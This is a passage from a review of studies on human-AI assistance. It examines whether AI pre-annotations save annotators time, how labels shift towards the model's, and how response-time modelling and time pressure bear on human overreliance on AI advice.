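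The other disappointing result comes from FrameNet annotation, which takes far more manual work. FrameNet is a database that describes word meanings through "frames", which are types of scene such as buying or moving. For each relevant word in a sentence, an annotator picks one of more than a thousand frames and marks the participants in the scene. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five annotators did this for Brazilian television news, first by hand and then, on new sentences, by revising the output of an automatic system called LOME.

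Annotators spent an average of 14.96 minutes per sentence by hand and 12.97 minutes with pre-annotations, a saving of 1.99 minutes, or 13%. Each sentence needed six or seven separate frame annotations, which helps explain the long times.

The 12 documents varied widely around that average. Revising was slower than working by hand in seven of them, although in one the gap was only 0.01 minutes. In another document, the time fell from 19.17 to 3.23 minutes per sentence. Treating the documents as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 minutes slower to 7.5 minutes faster, so the data are compatible with no saving.

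Two features of the design also favoured the pre-annotations. The manual phase always came first, so the annotators had more practice by the time they revised. The recorded revision time covered edits and removals, so it may leave out time spent reading suggestions that the annotators then accepted.

### Six radiologists and one average

Medical reading studies use a similar design. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists judged 258 cases twice. Half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists worked alone the first time. After a break of at least two weeks, they used a commercial AI system that drew a box around the suspicious area and showed how likely it was to be malignant. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

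Kwon and colleagues report that the median reading time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The radiologists' scores became significantly better at ranking cancers above harmless lesions.

Halving the reading time does not describe what happened to most of the radiologists.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
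|---|---|---|
| 1 (17) | 9.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 2 (1) | 3.0 s | 2.4 s |
| 3 (14) | 5.7 s | 5.2 s |
| 4 (38) | 3.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 5 (1) | 2.6 s | 2.0 s |
| 6 (1) | 2.1 s | 2.2 s |

Five of the six radiologists' medians changed by less than a second, and the difference was not significant for radiologists 3 and 6. The overall unaided median of 6.0 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the individual results. Five radiologists had unaided medians below 6.0 seconds, and the quartiles that Kwon and colleagues give for each radiologist imply that at least 58% of all unaided readings took less than 6 seconds. The overall unaided median must therefore be lower than 6.0 seconds.

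Radiologist 1 accounts for much of the apparent gain. A quarter of this person's unaided readings took 40 seconds or more, whereas with AI three-quarters took 4 seconds or less. The AI may have resolved a lot of hesitation, but interruptions during the first session, remembering cases or getting used to the software could have produced the same pattern. The other radiologists had little time left to save because they already took only about 2 seconds to examine an image, draw a box and give a score.

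### Why some suggestions save time and others don't

The amount of manual work that a suggestion replaces partly explains why suggestions saved time on some tasks and not others. They saved time on outlining regions, dividing up videos and building four-part labels, which all take many actions, but not on ticking themes, which takes few. FrameNet annotation doesn't fit this pattern, because it takes a lot of manual work but the saving was small and uncertain.

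Poor suggestions might explain the exception. FrameNet annotators accepted only 6.6% of LOME's annotations unchanged and deleted about 20%. LOME also supplied only 34% of the participants that the guidelines require, mainly because it can't mark participants that a sentence implies but doesn't mention. Belcavello and colleagues describe an earlier FrameNet experiment, published in 2009 by Ines Rehbein and colleagues, that varied the quality of suggestions. Annotators got no suggestions, an automatic system's output, or correct annotations to which the researchers had added errors. They were faster with the altered annotations than with no suggestions, but pre-annotation had no significant overall effect on time.

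*Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a medieval Latin project in which an annotator corrected a model's analysis of how the words in each sentence depend on one another. The project retrained the model after each of nine rounds of corrections. The share of words needing correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 to 0.50 minutes. Better suggestions probably helped, but nine rounds of practice would have helped too, and the project had no comparison group that worked without suggestions.

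The quality of the suggestions can't fully explain the time savings either. Annotators changed three-quarters of the suggested video segments and still saved 23% of their time. On the most complex industrial images, the area shared by the suggested and correct regions was only 32% of their combined area, yet annotation time fell by 73%.

Whether the annotator can reuse part of a partly wrong suggestion seems to matter more. Moving a boundary by a second is much quicker than creating a segment, and a bad outline may still have long stretches that need no correction. But if LOME picks the wrong frame, the annotator has to search for the right one much as they would without a suggestion, then redo the participants, which differ from frame to frame. In the formula, r is low for the video segments, even though most of them contain errors, and close to 1 for a wrong frame.

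Suggestions also differ in how long they take to check. An annotator can see at a glance where an outline misses an edge, but must read an excerpt to tell whether "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" fits it. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators therefore had to read nearly as much as the control group, plus the suggestions.

None of the recent experiments separately varied the amount of manual work, the effort of checking suggestions, and the quality of the suggestions, so this account rests on comparisons between very different tasks. A cleaner test would keep the images and suggestions the same and vary what annotators have to enter. If manual work is the main factor, suggesting an object's outline should save far more time than suggesting its name.

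### Labels that move towards the model's

Faster work has little value if annotators just reproduce the model's answers. Schroeder and colleagues found the clearest shift toward the model, on a task where suggestions saved no time. They counted a theme as chosen if at least three of five annotators ticked it. Unaided groups chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, and groups that saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%.

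Showing people the model's suggestions also makes the model look better than it is when their labels are used to evaluate it. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The number of excerpts labeled as people saying they based health decisions on data also rose from 4 to 19. The unaided majority isn't necessarily right on subjective questions like these, but a developer who wants an independent check on GPT-4 can't get one from people who have seen its answers.

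The shift in the video study was smaller. Annotators who saw the suggestions agreed slightly more (0.67 versus 0.62 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their start and end times for events matched more closely. The variety of event labels hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues think annotators used the suggestions mainly as a framework for timing. But closer boundaries probably don't explain the rise in agreement, because the researchers measured agreement in 25-second blocks, and moving a boundary by a second or two rarely changes a block's label. Annotators may have adopted the model's larger divisions or some of its labels.

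In the FrameNet study, the revised annotations were slightly more similar to LOME's output (0.78, where 1 means identical) than to the handmade annotations (0.75). The similarity between LOME's unrevised output and the handmade annotations was 0.63. Part of the difference between the revised and handmade annotations may be ordinary disagreement, because the person who revised a sentence was not the one who had annotated it by hand. Belcavello and colleagues don't report how similar two unaided annotators would be.

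The ultrasound study allows a more direct test because the correct diagnosis is known. The AI was wrong on 33 of the 258 cases. On those cases, 45% of the radiologists' unaided judgements were correct, compared with 36% of their assisted ones. Their overall accuracy implies a rise from about 84% to 91% on the other 225 cases. With assistance, the radiologists' judgements shifted towards the AI's whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy rose slightly because the AI was usually right.

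Hellwig and colleagues did not measure any such shift, so some of their 30% saving could come from annotators accepting labels they would otherwise have changed.

### Predicted savings and measured savings

People who use AI suggestions may feel faster without saving time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between expected and actual time savings on 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a passage. The researchers asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take alone and with help, randomly assigning each person to imagine help from either AI or another participant. They also timed 1,001 people, randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o. The two samples had 307 people in common.

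| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Measured | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |

The measured saving was not statistically significant. On the easier version of each task, people with AI were 10 seconds slower on average. People predicted their unaided times well, so almost all of the error in their predictions was for AI-assisted work. They seem to have overlooked the time spent writing prompts (about 49 seconds) and reading replies (about 38 seconds).

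The size of this gap doesn't carry over to annotation. Participants in the AI group had to prompt the chatbot at least once even if they already knew the answer, whereas a pre-annotation appears without prompting. Newer models would do better than GPT-4o on hard tasks, but they can't save much time on a problem like 27 + 56, where the time goes into prompting the chatbot and reading its answer. The finding that people are poor judges of how long assisted work takes may well carry over.

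Experience with AI did not correct the error. In another experiment, with 592 people, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone. Afterwards, those who had used AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster on easy tasks. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

One reason could be that people mistake reduced effort for reduced time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found in a companion study of 1,237 people that AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while average times did not differ significantly. The correlation between effort and time was 0.26, so each explained about 7% of the variation in the other. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but it added almost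 two minutes to a logic problem that people had expected it to shorten by more than two minutes, because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow.

Similarly, Schroeder and colleagues' annotators rated the suggestions as helpful and, in the New York experiment, felt more confident in their answers than the control group, but they took longer.

*Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025) describes its system as making annotation more efficient. Nine participants checked a language model's analysis of the moral argument in tweets about vaccines. All nine said that the model's explanations reduced their mental load, and they reported taking between 30 and 90 minutes per batch of 50 tweets. The paper gives no time for the same work without the model, so these self-reported times could not show a saving even if they were accurate.

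## How quickly people accept or reject advice

Van Maanen and colleagues ran two experiments in which people agreed or disagreed with advice about X-rays. Participants responded slightly more slowly when they thought the advice came from AI. The average time for a whole annotation task doesn't show how long an annotator takes to accept or reject a suggested label, or whether that time depends on where the suggestion came from.

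### Advice about broken bones

Van Maanen and colleagues advertised the experiments online as a data-labelling job. Each X-ray of a hand, arm, leg or foot appeared with a line of advice above it, such as "AI: Fractured" or "Other participants: Not fractured". Participants pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. They judged the same 196 images, half of them with a fracture, in one block with AI advice and another with human advice. The researchers invented both sources and chose how often the advice would be right.

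In the second experiment, the human advice supposedly came from trained radiologists. The researchers expected this to widen the gap between human and AI advice, but the gap in response time roughly halved.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 46 | 46 |
| Supposed human advisors | Other participants | Radiologists |
| Advice correct | About 65% | 60% |
| Extra time with AI advice | 90 ms | 47 ms |
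| Agreed with correct advice | 82% | 84% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 26% | 22% |
| Extra time when advice was wrong | 125 ms | No clear difference |

People rejected most of the wrong advice, so they were judging the images. In the first experiment, the supposed source of the advice made no clear difference to how often they agreed with it. In the second, they agreed slightly less often with advice attributed to AI than with advice attributed to radiologists when it correctly identified an unbroken bone (88% versus 92%).

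A coding error in the first experiment made the AI advice correct 64% of the time, compared with 67% for the human advice. This difference can't explain the delay. If wrong advice adds 125 ms, three more wrong pieces of advice in every 100 add only about 4 ms to the average, and the analysis also adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

A delay of 90 ms per image would add a minute and a half to an annotator's work over 1,000 images. The delay is more interesting as a possible sign of how people treat AI advice.

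### More caution or weaker evidence

An AI label could slow people down in at least three ways. They might take in evidence more slowly, want more of it before answering, or start out less inclined to agree. The last of these would slow agreement and speed up disagreement.

To distinguish these, van Maanen and colleagues fitted the linear ballistic accumulator, with one running total for "agree" and another for "disagree". They estimated how fast each total rose, how far it was from the threshold at the start, and the non-decision time.

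They compared four main versions of the model:

1. Speed and distance could both depend on the supposed advisor, on whether the advice was correct, and on the answer.
2. Speed could no longer depend on the advisor.
3. Distance could also no longer depend on whether the advice was correct.
4. Distance could depend only on the advisor.

Each version had two forms, one with the same non-decision time for both keys and one with a different time for each. The researchers scored all eight models on how well they would predict data left out of the fit, with lower scores being better. This guards against choosing a complicated model just because it can fit noise.

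In the first experiment, a form of version 2 had the best (lowest) score, 43,330, compared with 43,400 for the better form of version 1. Allowing evidence to build up at different speeds for AI and human advice therefore didn't improve the predictions. The estimated distances were larger for AI advice. Van Maanen and colleagues concluded that people were more cautious with AI advice but got equally strong evidence from the image.

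| Answer and advice | Exp. 1: human | Exp. 1: AI | Probability AI is higher | Exp. 2: human | Exp. 2: AI | Probability AI is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, correct advice | 3.51 | 3.90 | 99% | 4.18 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Disagree, correct advice | 3.68 | 3.83 | 82% | 3.13 | 3.01 | 31% |
| Agree, wrong advice | 2.58 | 2.84 | 94% | 2.90 | 3.03 | 70% |
| Disagree, wrong advice | 4.43 | 4.57 | 93% | 4.23 | 4.43 | 83% |

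The units of distance are arbitrary, but dividing a distance by a speed gives a time. When the advice was correct in the first experiment, the total for "agree" rose at 4.01 units per second. At that speed, the extra distance of 0.39 units would take about 0.1 seconds, close to the measured delay of 90 ms.

### Doubts about the threshold

The evidence for a higher threshold is weaker in the second experiment. None of its four probabilities exceeds 83%, and 50% would mean the data favour neither direction. For people who disagreed with correct advice, the threshold was more likely to be lower than higher with AI.

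Version 1 also did best in the second experiment, beating version 2 by more than 130 points, even though people accumulated evidence at almost the same average speed for AI and human advice. When they agreed with correct advice, for example, the estimated speeds were 4.64 for AI and 4.70 for radiologists. The AI label may have sped up some people and slowed down others, so that the differences cancelled out. If so, the label affected how fast individuals accumulated evidence as well as making people more cautious.

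The researchers estimate that a general leaning towards agreement had between 5 and 30 times as large an effect as the AI label. When the human advice in the first experiment was wrong, the distance was 2.58 for agreeing and 4.43 for disagreeing. Van Maanen and colleagues interpret this as a preference that people had before they judged the image, which would be sensible because most of the advice was right.

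But the leaning toward "agree" depended on whether the advice was correct. With correct advice, it nearly vanished in the first experiment and reversed in the second, where the distance to "disagree" was shorter. People can't know whether advice is correct before they look at the X-ray, so a prior preference can't explain this pattern. The estimated distances must partly reflect something that happens during the judgement, and the small difference between AI and human advice might too.

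Reading time is another possible explanation for the delay. None of the eight models allowed non-decision time to differ between AI and human advice. The estimates for it were also very short, between 0.11 and 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.42 seconds in Ratcliff and McKoon's moving-dots experiment, where people had nothing to read. Some of the time spent reading the advice has therefore probably ended up in the estimated decision time. If people looked longer at the line of advice when it came from AI, the models could only represent that as slower evidence or a higher threshold. (The words themselves can't explain the delay, since "AI" is shorter than "Other participants".)

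Participants also worked under time pressure. If they hadn't answered after a randomly varying time, they saw a message asking for faster responses. People usually lower their thresholds when they hurry, so the difference could be larger or smaller for annotators who work at their own pace.

Neither experiment had a group without advice, so it is unclear whether AI advice slowed people down or human advice sped them up. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed the labels, although they mention similar studies in which up to 95% of participants believed them.

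### An AI label with no AI behind it

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, used the drift-diffusion model to study what people do when they believe that an AI is helping them but none is. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. They wore electrodes, and the researchers told them that an AI system would use their stress levels to adjust the difficulty of the task for 200 trials and would be inactive for another 200. The timing was random throughout.

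The 58 people in the analysis took an average of 604 ms and were 90.1% accurate with the sham AI "active", compared with 611 ms and 89.4% with it "inactive". In the fitted model, evidence built up faster when people believed the AI was active, and the threshold, which reflects caution, was slightly higher. The faster buildup more than offset the extra caution, so people were both quicker and more accurate.

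Half the participants had read that the AI system improved performance, and the other half had read that it worsened performance and increased stress. The description made no clear difference to speed or accuracy. Kloft and colleagues call the improvement with the sham AI a placebo effect, but it was small, about a third of the effect of practice, which made people 23 ms faster in the second half of the experiment.

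Only 27 of the 64 people questioned said they had fully believed in the system, and the effect on response time didn't depend on belief, which is surprising for a placebo effect. But the researchers asked about belief only after revealing the deception, so some people may have claimed more suspicion than they had felt.

The AI label was associated with a slightly higher threshold both here and in the X-ray experiments, but with faster responses here and slower responses in the X-ray experiments. An analyst looking only at average response times would have missed the similarity in thresholds.

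In *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), by contrast, the model attributed people's preferences between AI and human advice to drift rate instead of the threshold or the starting point. In the experiment, 102 students were asked whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in 30 hypothetical situations, and they leaned towards AI for factual questions and towards people for social ones. The drift-rate result is compatible with the X-ray experiments, because a higher threshold delays both answers and so can't explain why someone prefers one of them. The students also had to read each situation and move a slider, which takes much longer than the quick choices the model was designed for.

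### Whether agreeing is faster than disagreeing

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing their own symptoms with AI, starts from the plausible expectation that people deliberate longer when advice contradicts their opinion. But even if people agree faster than they disagree, the contradiction may not be the reason. If the advice is usually right, people who agree with it are usually giving the correct answer, and correct answers may be fast for other reasons.

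An experiment with computer-animated faces can separate the two. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) asked 199 people whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. A face above the dots said "left" or "right" 0.3 seconds after the dots appeared. The researchers tested whether people followed trustworthy-looking faces more readily and found that trustworthiness made no difference. The average response took 1,457 ms with trustworthy-looking faces and 1,458 ms with untrustworthy-looking ones.

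Whether people followed the advice did make a difference, and its direction depended on whether the advice was right.

| Item and advice | How often people followed the advice | Faster response |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, always correct | 98% | Following, by 259 ms |
| Hard, correct | 79% | Following, by 259 ms |
| Hard, wrong | 39% | Departing, by 105 ms |

In all three cases, the faster response was the correct one. Agreement was therefore not always faster than disagreement, since people rejected wrong advice on hard items faster than they accepted it. People seem to have responded quickly when their answer matched what they could see in the dots.

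Agreement still mattered, though. Combining these differences with the average times on hard items gives four approximate response times:

| Hard items | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice | 1,330 ms | 1,507 ms |
| Disagreed with the advice | 1,402 ms | 1,589 ms |

Correct answers were about 180 ms faster than wrong ones, whether or not people agreed with the advice. Agreeing was about 75 ms faster than disagreeing, whether or not the answer was correct. So correctness had more than twice as large an effect on response time as agreement did.

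These results are correlational, because people chose for themselves whether to follow the advice. The dots moved partly at random, so some hard items would have been slightly clearer than others, and people would have answered those faster and more accurately. Van der Biest and colleagues also planned the comparison across difficulty levels only as an exploratory analysis.

Whether people seem faster when they follow advice than when they reject it can depend on how much of the advice is correct. On the hard items, 78% of the advice was correct, and an analyst who pooled those items would find that people who followed the advice were about 150 ms faster than people who rejected it. If only 20% had been correct and people had otherwise behaved the same way, the analyst would find that those who followed the advice were about 30 ms slower.

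The X-ray experiments fit this account fairly well. In the first, the total for "agree" rose at 4.01 units per second when the advice was correct, and the total for "disagree" rose at 4.05 when it was wrong, so the images supported rejecting wrong advice about as strongly as accepting correct advice. In the second, people accepted most of the correct advice and rejected most of the wrong advice, and took about the same time to do each.

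### Comparisons with unaided answers

Even if people accept advice faster than they reject it, the advice may not save them time. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with and without an automated suggestion. In their first experiment, when the suggestions were right 82% of the time, responses were slower after a wrong suggestion than after a right one, by 77 ms on hard shapes and 50 ms on easy ones. The analysis seems to cover only correct answers, so it compares people who rejected a wrong suggestion with people who accepted a right one. The gaps are similar to the 75 ms estimated for agreement in the dots experiment.

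In a second experiment, which mixed aided and unaided trials, the students were fastest on average with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions again slowed them down, by 54 ms on hard shapes and 38 ms on easy ones. The researchers had excluded four people from the first experiment for answering incorrectly more than half the time on hard shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong. People who accept nearly every suggestion might take equally long over right and wrong ones, so excluding them could make the average slowdown look larger.

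Comparing decisions made with and without advice can also show how advice changes them. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close together, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Wrong advice made people slower and less accurate.

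The researchers fitted an accumulator model in which advice could speed up the accumulation of evidence for the recommended answer ("excitation") or slow it down for the other answer ("inhibition"). Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that researchers estimate both effects by comparing these speeds with those in unaided trials.

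The 2021 experiment mainly found inhibition. As an invented example, suppose the total for "conflict" has to rise by 1 unit and normally rises at 2 units per second. If the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict" and this slows the rise to 1.6 units per second, a person who still answers correctly takes 0.63 seconds instead of 0.50. Rejecting the advice therefore takes longer, even though the person has not become more cautious.

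In *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023), people mostly used an aid that was right 75% of the time as an advisor, while an aid that was right 95% of the time also contributed evidence directly to the answer it recommended. People were slower when they correctly rejected wrong advice than on matching trials without an aid. The more reliable aid had larger effects on both speed and choice.

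This explanation is compatible with a higher threshold for AI advice. Strickland and colleagues compared advice with no advice, whereas van Maanen and colleagues compared two supposed sources of advice. An AI label could make people more cautious while the advice itself still slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer.

The pattern can differ when people answer before they see the advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief by setting a slider, saw an AI recommendation, and could then move the slider. Those who took longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to change their belief, and changed it by more. Participants had to move the slider to accept a recommendation that differed from their first answer, but not to reject it, so moving the slider may account for part of the extra time.

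## Whether taking longer means relying less on the AI

A quick answer can look as if someone accepted an AI suggestion without thinking, and a slow one as if they checked it first. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) outlines the psychological theory behind this idea, in which people think either quickly and automatically, using shortcuts, or slowly and deliberately, with effort.

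Inferring from a longer response time that someone relied less on the AI assumes that time reflects mental effort and that effort reduces reliance. The inference works for extreme cases, since nobody can read a 60-word sentence in half a second. Otherwise, either assumption can fail. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), people took longer with an augmented-reality display than with a flat map. But when the researchers subtracted the time people spent finding their first options, the two displays no longer differed significantly for people without AI help. Someone who thinks hard may also still be convinced by a wrong suggestion.

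### What time pressure does

If people accept AI suggestions less critically when they answer quickly, hurrying them should make them accept more wrong suggestions. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles about sick aliens. Participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose one of five medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that the participant's answer matched.

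Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Under time pressure, a timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, though people could still answer after it reached zero.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on recommendations shown with the puzzle did not clearly increase under time pressure (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with a timer throughout or without one.

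| Second experiment | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with the puzzle | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Recommendation after a first answer | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |
| No AI | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |

This time, overreliance on recommendations shown with the puzzle rose significantly (p = 0.008). Some of the increase could be coincidence, because hurried people make more mistakes and some of those will match the AI's. Time pressure lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 without AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 with the recommendation on screen, so relying on the AI was a reasonable way to cope with the timer.

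Analysts of annotation times usually want to know whether people who are quick without being hurried also rely more on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues report that they do, but the correlations and p-values they give are inconsistent. They report correlations between overreliance and response time of −0.04 with timers (p = 0.0008) and −0.02 without (p < 0.0001). With 138 people, a correlation of −0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.6, and a p-value of 0.0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28. The reported correlations may be regression coefficients. If so, the direction is probably right, but the strength of the relationship is unknown.

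Even a strong correlation would show only that quicker people overrely more often. Those people might be no quicker on the items where they accept a wrong suggestion than on other items.

### Later results on time pressure

In a more recent experiment, time pressure made people rely more heavily on the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI in about 7% of cases. This was no more common under time pressure, but the errors in those cases were larger.

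A percentage can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert's final answer is 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression based on the same idea. They found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

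Hurrying can also make people rely less on the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Participants were more likely to switch to the recommendation when they had more time to reconsider.

The timing of the recommendation may explain the difference. If it appears with the item, the quickest response is to accept it, so a fast response would suggest reliance. If people answer before seeing it, the quickest response is to keep their answer, so a fast response would suggest independence. Swaroop and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, because overreliance rose somewhat under time pressure even when people answered first. However, their timer also shortened the time for the first answer, which may have left people less sure of it.

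### Making people slow down

Some designs are meant to keep people from accepting the AI's suggestions too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such "cognitive forcing functions", including making people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation and making them wait for it. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the study had 200 participants, and the designs helped more than explanations did when the AI was wrong. Participants disliked the designs, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

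*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. So there is stronger evidence that they reduce reliance than that they help people tell good advice from bad.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found such designs can increase uncritical acceptance.

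Response time is a particularly poor measure of effort in these experiments, because a ten-second wait adds ten seconds whether or not the person studies the item. Asking people for a first answer also adds time, but it may make them want to stick to that answer. If they then rely less on the AI, the extra time may not be the reason.

### Higher stakes and longer decisions

People may also slow down because they have more to lose. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked participants to diagnose a fictional bone disease in virtual creatures made of blocks. Participants judged 40 images alone, then the same images in a different order with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them.

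Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed 52 of them, 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could lose a £1.50 bonus. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, participants could lose £4.50, and the accuracy target was stricter. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

The raised-stakes group took longer with the AI and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Johnson reports both differences as statistically significant, but the evidence for the difference in time is unclear, because the reported gap of 0.44 standard deviations would normally give a p-value of about 0.12 in groups this small.

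To separate reliance from mere agreement, Johnson also analyzed just the images on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, the median participant corrected 61% of their wrong first answers with low stakes and 67% with raised stakes (p = 0.51). When the AI was wrong, the median participant kept 42% of their right first answers with low stakes and 33% with raised stakes (p = 0.054). The second result suggests more deference to wrong advice under raised stakes, but the difference could be due to chance. Each person received only 12 wrong recommendations, so their score on this measure depends on very few answers.

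Johnson then tested whether people relied more or less on the AI when they took longer to decide. The table shows how the odds of each response changed when a decision took one standard deviation longer. The raised-stakes figures are the product of Johnson's estimates for time and for its interaction with stakes.

| Change in odds with a longer decision | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
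| Switching to the AI's answer when it was right | × 0.58 | × 0.84 |
| Keeping a right first answer when the AI was wrong | × 3.09 | × 0.99 |

With low stakes, people who took longer relied less on the AI, which fits the common inference, but they rejected good advice more often as well as bad. With raised stakes, the time people took was almost unrelated to whether they resisted wrong advice. If people deciding at average speed kept 40% of their right answers against wrong advice (an invented figure), the estimates imply they would keep 67% on slower decisions with low stakes and still 40% with raised stakes.

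Johnson goes further and concludes that people with raised stakes deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer. The estimates don't support that, because an odds ratio of 0.99 means the relationship disappeared rather than reversed. The evidence that the relationship differed between the two groups is stronger, since the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

The experiment also had no group that judged the images twice without AI. Someone unsure about an image may give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. With only two possible diagnoses, the new answer may happen to match the AI's, and it then counts as reliance. Such changes are probably most common on difficult images, which also take longer, so they could distort the relationship between time and reliance.

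### Slow responses to persuasive explanations

A suggestion that comes with an argument gives people more to think about. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

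People shown the extremely persuasive explanations took the longest to respond. Reliance was highest with neutral explanations, although the researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. Only the neutral group followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Much of the extra reliance among people given explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would help explain why following a mostly correct AI more often did not make people more accurate.

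These results only partly support the common inference that taking longer means relying less on the AI. People shown extremely persuasive explanations were slower than people shown neutral ones and seem to have relied on the AI somewhat less. They were also slower than people shown only a prediction, but there is no clear evidence that they relied on the AI less than that group did.

The second comparison is also less fair because timing started at different moments. For people who saw only the prediction, it started when the prediction appeared. For the others, it started after the whole explanation had appeared word by word, so they had already had some time to think. But their response times probably still include reading, because the text appeared much faster than most people read. A quarter of the words came with a delay of up to a quarter of a second and the rest with none, which works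 out to about 16 words per second or faster.

Explanations in the three styles were similar in length and reading level, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain why people took longest with the most persuasive ones. People may have been weighing the argument or been put off by its exaggerated language. The timing analysis was exploratory, and response times varied widely. Marusich and colleagues don't report whether each person followed the AI less often when answering more slowly.

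### "Cognitive surrender" without response times

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their experiments at the Wharton School, people solved seven reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others.

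The table shows how often people who had consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers.

| Experiment | Condition | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No time limit | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| 3 | No incentives or feedback | 80.0% |
| 3 | Incentives and feedback | 57.7% |

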